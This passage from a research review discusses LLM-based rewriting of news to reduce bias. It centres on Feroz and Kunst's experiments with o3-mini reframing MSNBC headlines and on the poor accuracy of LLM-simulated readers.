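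An audit like this should catch the activists from "various perspectives" and the reversed conclusion about self-driving cars. It would also flag the change from "exposed" to "described", which deliberately reduces certainty, so someone has to specify which changes are intentional. It wouldn't detect that the source sentence was false.

Checking whether a sentence is true requires outside evidence. *The "10th Juror"* retrieves law and guidance, which help to decide whether wording stigmatizes a group but not whether the events described took place. After each rewrite, the system runs its bias detector again and compares sentence vectors to check that the meaning has been kept. A rewrite that blamed the wrong person could pass both checks.

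Tools that cite documents may do better. Hagar and colleagues asked three tools about 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers on the attempt to ban TikTok in the US. NotebookLM, which links its answers to passages in the documents, had unsupported content in 2 of 15 answers, compared with 10 of 25 for ChatGPT and Gemini. With so few answers, the gap could be due to chance. Most of the errors were unsupported interpretations and lost attributions, which a check of only names and numbers would have missed.

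Automated fact-checkers are also sensitive to wording. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) found that rewriting a claim can change a model's estimate of how strongly the evidence supports it. A neutral rewrite might therefore pass a check that the source sentence failed, even if both made the same claim. Some disputes remain even when people agree on the facts. Two historians could accept the same account of the fighting in Jerusalem and still disagree about whether "liberated" is the right word.

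The remaining option is to show each edit to a person for approval, as UnBias-Plus does. This works best when the reviewer knows what happened. A reporter who spoke to the two former officials would see at once that "chosen to accept refugees" had lost the surprise, while an editor with only the sentence might not. But the reporter may be attached to the original slant and reject good edits.

Approval may protect facts better than it protects voice. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, people who relied heavily on the LLM said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as people who had written without the LLM.

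## Whether readers respond to rewritten news

Most human ratings of learned editors come from people asked to look for bias. Crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's edits to those of Wikipedia's editors, raters found that Kuo and colleagues' rewrites removed bias from many crime reports, and German volunteers found rewritten paragraphs more gender-fair. But a reader can agree that a headline sounds neutral and still not believe it, so Feroz and Kunst measured trust in two experiments with US readers in 2025. They registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which left less room to pick favorable results afterward.

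### One headline in three versions

The researchers took opinion headlines, each with a one-line teaser, from the website of MSNBC, a liberal news channel. A group of 121 conservatives rated 20 of them, and the researchers kept the ten that this group trusted least. Average trust in those ten ranged from 3.38 to 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7. Because trust in these headlines started low, it had a lot of room to rise, and an editor would probably raise it less on milder headlines.

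OpenAI's o3-mini, a small LLM from January 2025, then rewrote each headline and teaser twice. The instructions in both prompts were to keep all facts and criticism and to make at most two edits per sentence unless more were strictly necessary. For the first experiment, the model could only swap charged words or short phrases for milder ones. For the second, it could restructure sentences and was told to use wording that "aligns with a conservative communication style".

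| Version | Headline | What the teaser says about the White House |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate | It "is targeting making it easier for businesses to discriminate" |
| Word swaps | Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate | It "is aiming at making it easier for businesses to discriminate" |
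| Reframing | Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination | It "intends to simplify hiring regulations", which "could permit" discrimination |

After the word swaps, the headline still accuses Trump of permitting discrimination. The swaps also introduce an error, because "criticism" suggests that Trump only spoke against the law, while the article is about an executive order.

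"Stance" has the same problem, and "viewed as" turns the accusation into an opinion without naming anyone who holds it. The reframed teaser also adds a new motive for the White House, which is to simplify regulations. Feroz and Kunst call this the policy's stated purpose, but it appears in neither the original headline nor its teaser.

### Milder words made no measurable difference

In the first experiment, 176 conservatives each read all ten headlines, seeing either the original or the word-swapped version of each at random. They rated each headline from 1 to 7 on whether it was trustworthy, whether it told the whole story and whether they would consider its perspective. At the end, they rated each article's anti-conservative bias from 0 to 6.

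None of the four ratings changed measurably. Trust rose by 0.05 points, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time (p = .415). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.17, so a large benefit is unlikely.

One subgroup, readers who scored low on cognitive flexibility (the ability to consider alternatives), seemed to become slightly more open to the softened headlines. But this was the only significant result in 12 such tests, and if the tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 46% of the time ($1-0.95^{12}$).

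Another 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side and did notice a small difference, rating the originals 63.1 out of 100 for anti-conservative bias and the rewrites 59.4. But readers of real news see only one version. Pryzant et al. and Ashkinaze et al. also had raters compare versions, so their results may overstate how much an ordinary reader would notice.

### Reframing raised trust

The second experiment used the same ten headlines three months later, with 176 new conservative participants and 172 liberal ones. This time, conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 points and their bias ratings fell by 0.34. They also found the headlines slightly more complete, by 0.15 points. Across both groups, willingness to consider the article's perspective rose by 0.19.

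Liberals' trust also rose, by 0.16 points, and they saw no more bias against their own side than before. Feroz and Kunst had been concerned that liberals would find the reframed headlines watered down.

An increase of 0.37 would move a typical headline in this set from a little below the middle of the scale to about the middle. Familiarity with the topic was much more strongly associated with trust. Readers one standard deviation more familiar with the topic gave ratings 0.89 points higher. The reframing raised trust in the headlines most among people who distrusted the media, by 0.36 points, compared with 0.17 points among people with high media trust.

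Feroz and Kunst conclude that readers respond to how a headline frames an issue, not to individual words. The gap between 0.05 and 0.37 is too large to be due to chance. But the second prompt both allowed deeper edits and asked for a conservative style. The experiments can't separate the effects of these two changes because nobody read headlines that o3-mini had restructured without a target audience.

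### Neutralizing or tailoring

Feroz and Kunst asked o3-mini for a conservative style, not a neutral one. If prompted for a liberal style, it would presumably have written a different headline from the same source, and the two could hardly both be neutral. They describe the edit as "audience-tailored reframing". They tested removing signs that a text comes from the other side, which they distinguish from making the text more accurate or less slanted, something they didn't test.

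The liberals' ratings suggest that the tailoring was mild, but those readers couldn't know what the rewrite had left out. Tailoring is easier to defend when readers ask for it. *News Customization with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) tests an app that lets people customize how it presents the news.

Separate groups of conservatives compared each original with its rewrite to check whether the meaning had changed. They reported an added, missing or changed factual claim in 24.0% of judgments for the word swaps and 38.1% for the reframings, the edit that had raised trust. They still rated the versions fairly similar overall, at 5.74 for the word swaps and 5.31 for the reframings on a scale where 7 means identical.

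Feroz and Kunst argue that changes in meaning didn't drive the increase in trust, because the results held when they controlled for how similar raters had found each original and its rewrite. This check is weaker than it sounds because each headline has a single similarity score for both versions, so controlling for it could hardly change the difference in trust between them. A more informative test would be whether trust rose just as much for the most faithful rewrites, although ten headlines are very few for that.

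No liberals rated whether the meaning had changed. A conservative who doubts that the order permits discrimination may consider "viewed as permitting" a fair summary, while a liberal may think it removes the article's main point. Liberals who saw both versions might have said that more claims had changed and trusted the reframed headline less.

### Other experiments with readers

*Partisan language in a polarized world* (Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested partisan wording on 1,121 Democrats and Republicans. In one experiment, participants judged fictional speakers who described the same event in different terms. The liberal wording might be "expand voting rights", the conservative wording "reduce election security" and the neutral wording "expand mail-in voting". Participants trusted the neutral speakers far more than speakers who used the other side's language. This agrees with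 the second MSNBC experiment, in which conservatives trusted liberal headlines more after o3-mini reframed them.

It may also explain why the word swaps failed. Changing "voting rights" to "mail-in voting" changes few words but removes a claim about what the policy achieves, while changing "license" to "permission" leaves the accusation intact. Whether an edit removes the partisan claim may therefore matter more than how many words it changes.

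The two studies differ on how people respond to their own side. Walker and colleagues found that partisans trusted speakers who used their own side's language more than neutral speakers, so liberals should have trusted the reframed MSNBC headlines less. Perhaps those headlines were still critical enough of Trump to satisfy them. The tasks also differed. Walker and colleagues asked about speakers instead of headlines, and their participants also received a detailed factual account of each event, which headline readers don't have, according to *More biased = more trustworthy?* (Dolan, 2025).

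Rewriting a full article may have less effect. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to write four versions of an article about disaster response and showed each version, and the original, to 45 US readers. Readers rated the neutral, balanced version 4.80 out of 7 for bias and 5.27 for trust, compared with 5.00 and 5.38 for the original. Neither difference was statistically reliable.

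Groups of 45 could easily miss effects as small as those in the MSNBC experiments. The researchers also chose an article from a mainstream source on a topic that wasn't too polarizing, so there may have been little bias to remove. But Feroz and Kunst give another reason to expect weaker effects on articles: a reader who reads past a neutral headline may find the original slant in the text below.

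It is also unclear how readers react when they learn that an LLM was involved. The abstract of the study by Khatiwada and colleagues reports a modest improvement in trust after disclosure, but the results section reports a small drop.

In two other studies, people rated text more favorably after an LLM had edited it. In *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism* (Kaeberlein and Alikanhi, 2025), six readers rated 11 news articles slightly more factual after GPT-4o had edited them, by 0.30 points on a scale from −3 to 3. With so few readers, this result is only suggestive. In *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan, 2024), GPT-4 rewrote Reddit replies that disagreed with an earlier comment, and people found the rewrites more open to the other view. But GPT-4 often achieved this by adding phrases such as "thank you for" and "I understand your", which credit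 the writer with courtesy that wasn't in the original.

Higher trust isn't always good for readers, because a milder description can mislead them. In the experiments in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023), people judged an act more favorably when "enhanced interrogation" replaced "torture", yet they considered both descriptions largely truthful. Knowing more about the act reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

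Feroz and Kunst didn't choose their headlines for accuracy, and they acknowledge that the same method could make people more receptive to false claims. They recommend reframing only verified material. They measured only what readers said about the headlines, so it's unknown whether anyone would have clicked on the articles or changed their mind after reading them.

### Simulated readers

Testing every version of an editor on people is slow and expensive, so a developer might use an LLM to simulate readers instead. Feroz and Kunst tried this in both experiments. For each participant, they gave o3-mini a profile that included the person's age, gender, race, politics, questionnaire scores and familiarity with each headline. The model then rated the same versions the person had seen.

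The table shows how much the edits changed the ratings of real and simulated conservatives.

| Rating | Word swaps: people | Word swaps: o3-mini | Reframing: people | Reframing: o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-conservative bias | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Would consider its perspective | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

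(The 0.32 comes from an analysis of people and simulated readers together, which gives slightly larger effects for people throughout.)

Five more OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, made the same mistake about the word swaps. All six predicted clear improvements on all four ratings, where people had shown none. In the second experiment, all six overestimated how much the reframing would reduce perceived bias, and three predicted a backfire among liberals that didn't happen. GPT-5, the newest and largest of the six, overestimated the most on three of the four ratings.

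The models also mispredicted which readers would respond. In all six, reframing increased trust more among simulated readers who identified strongly with their political side. Human readers showed no such pattern, but their distrust of the media did affect their response. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) discusses the related problem that a simulation can predict individual answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes correlate.

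The simulation may have exaggerated differences in tone, because each simulated reader received all ten headlines in one prompt while people saw them one at a time. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) found that different ways of setting up simulated participants can produce very different estimates of the same effect.

Agreement among the six models is weak evidence that they are right, since they all come from one company. Even models from different companies may not be independent, because *Wrong Together* (2026) finds that different models share part of their error in simulated survey answers. Adding more simulated readers narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the estimate. For trust in the word-swapped headlines, o3-mini's interval ran from 0.23 to 0.32, well above the 0.05 that people showed.

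A developer who tested the word-swapping editor only on these models would therefore have released a tool with no measurable benefit for readers. But the models correctly ranked reframing above word swaps, so they might help developers decide which versions to test on people first.

Even for ranking, a detailed profile can make the predictions worse. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, had two LLMs predict which headline had won the most clicks in past tests by the website Upworthy. The models picked the winner 39% and 42% of the time with ten demographic profiles, compared with 55% and 62% when the prompt described only a generic reader. All 188 tests had a clear winner, so closer contests would probably be harder to predict.
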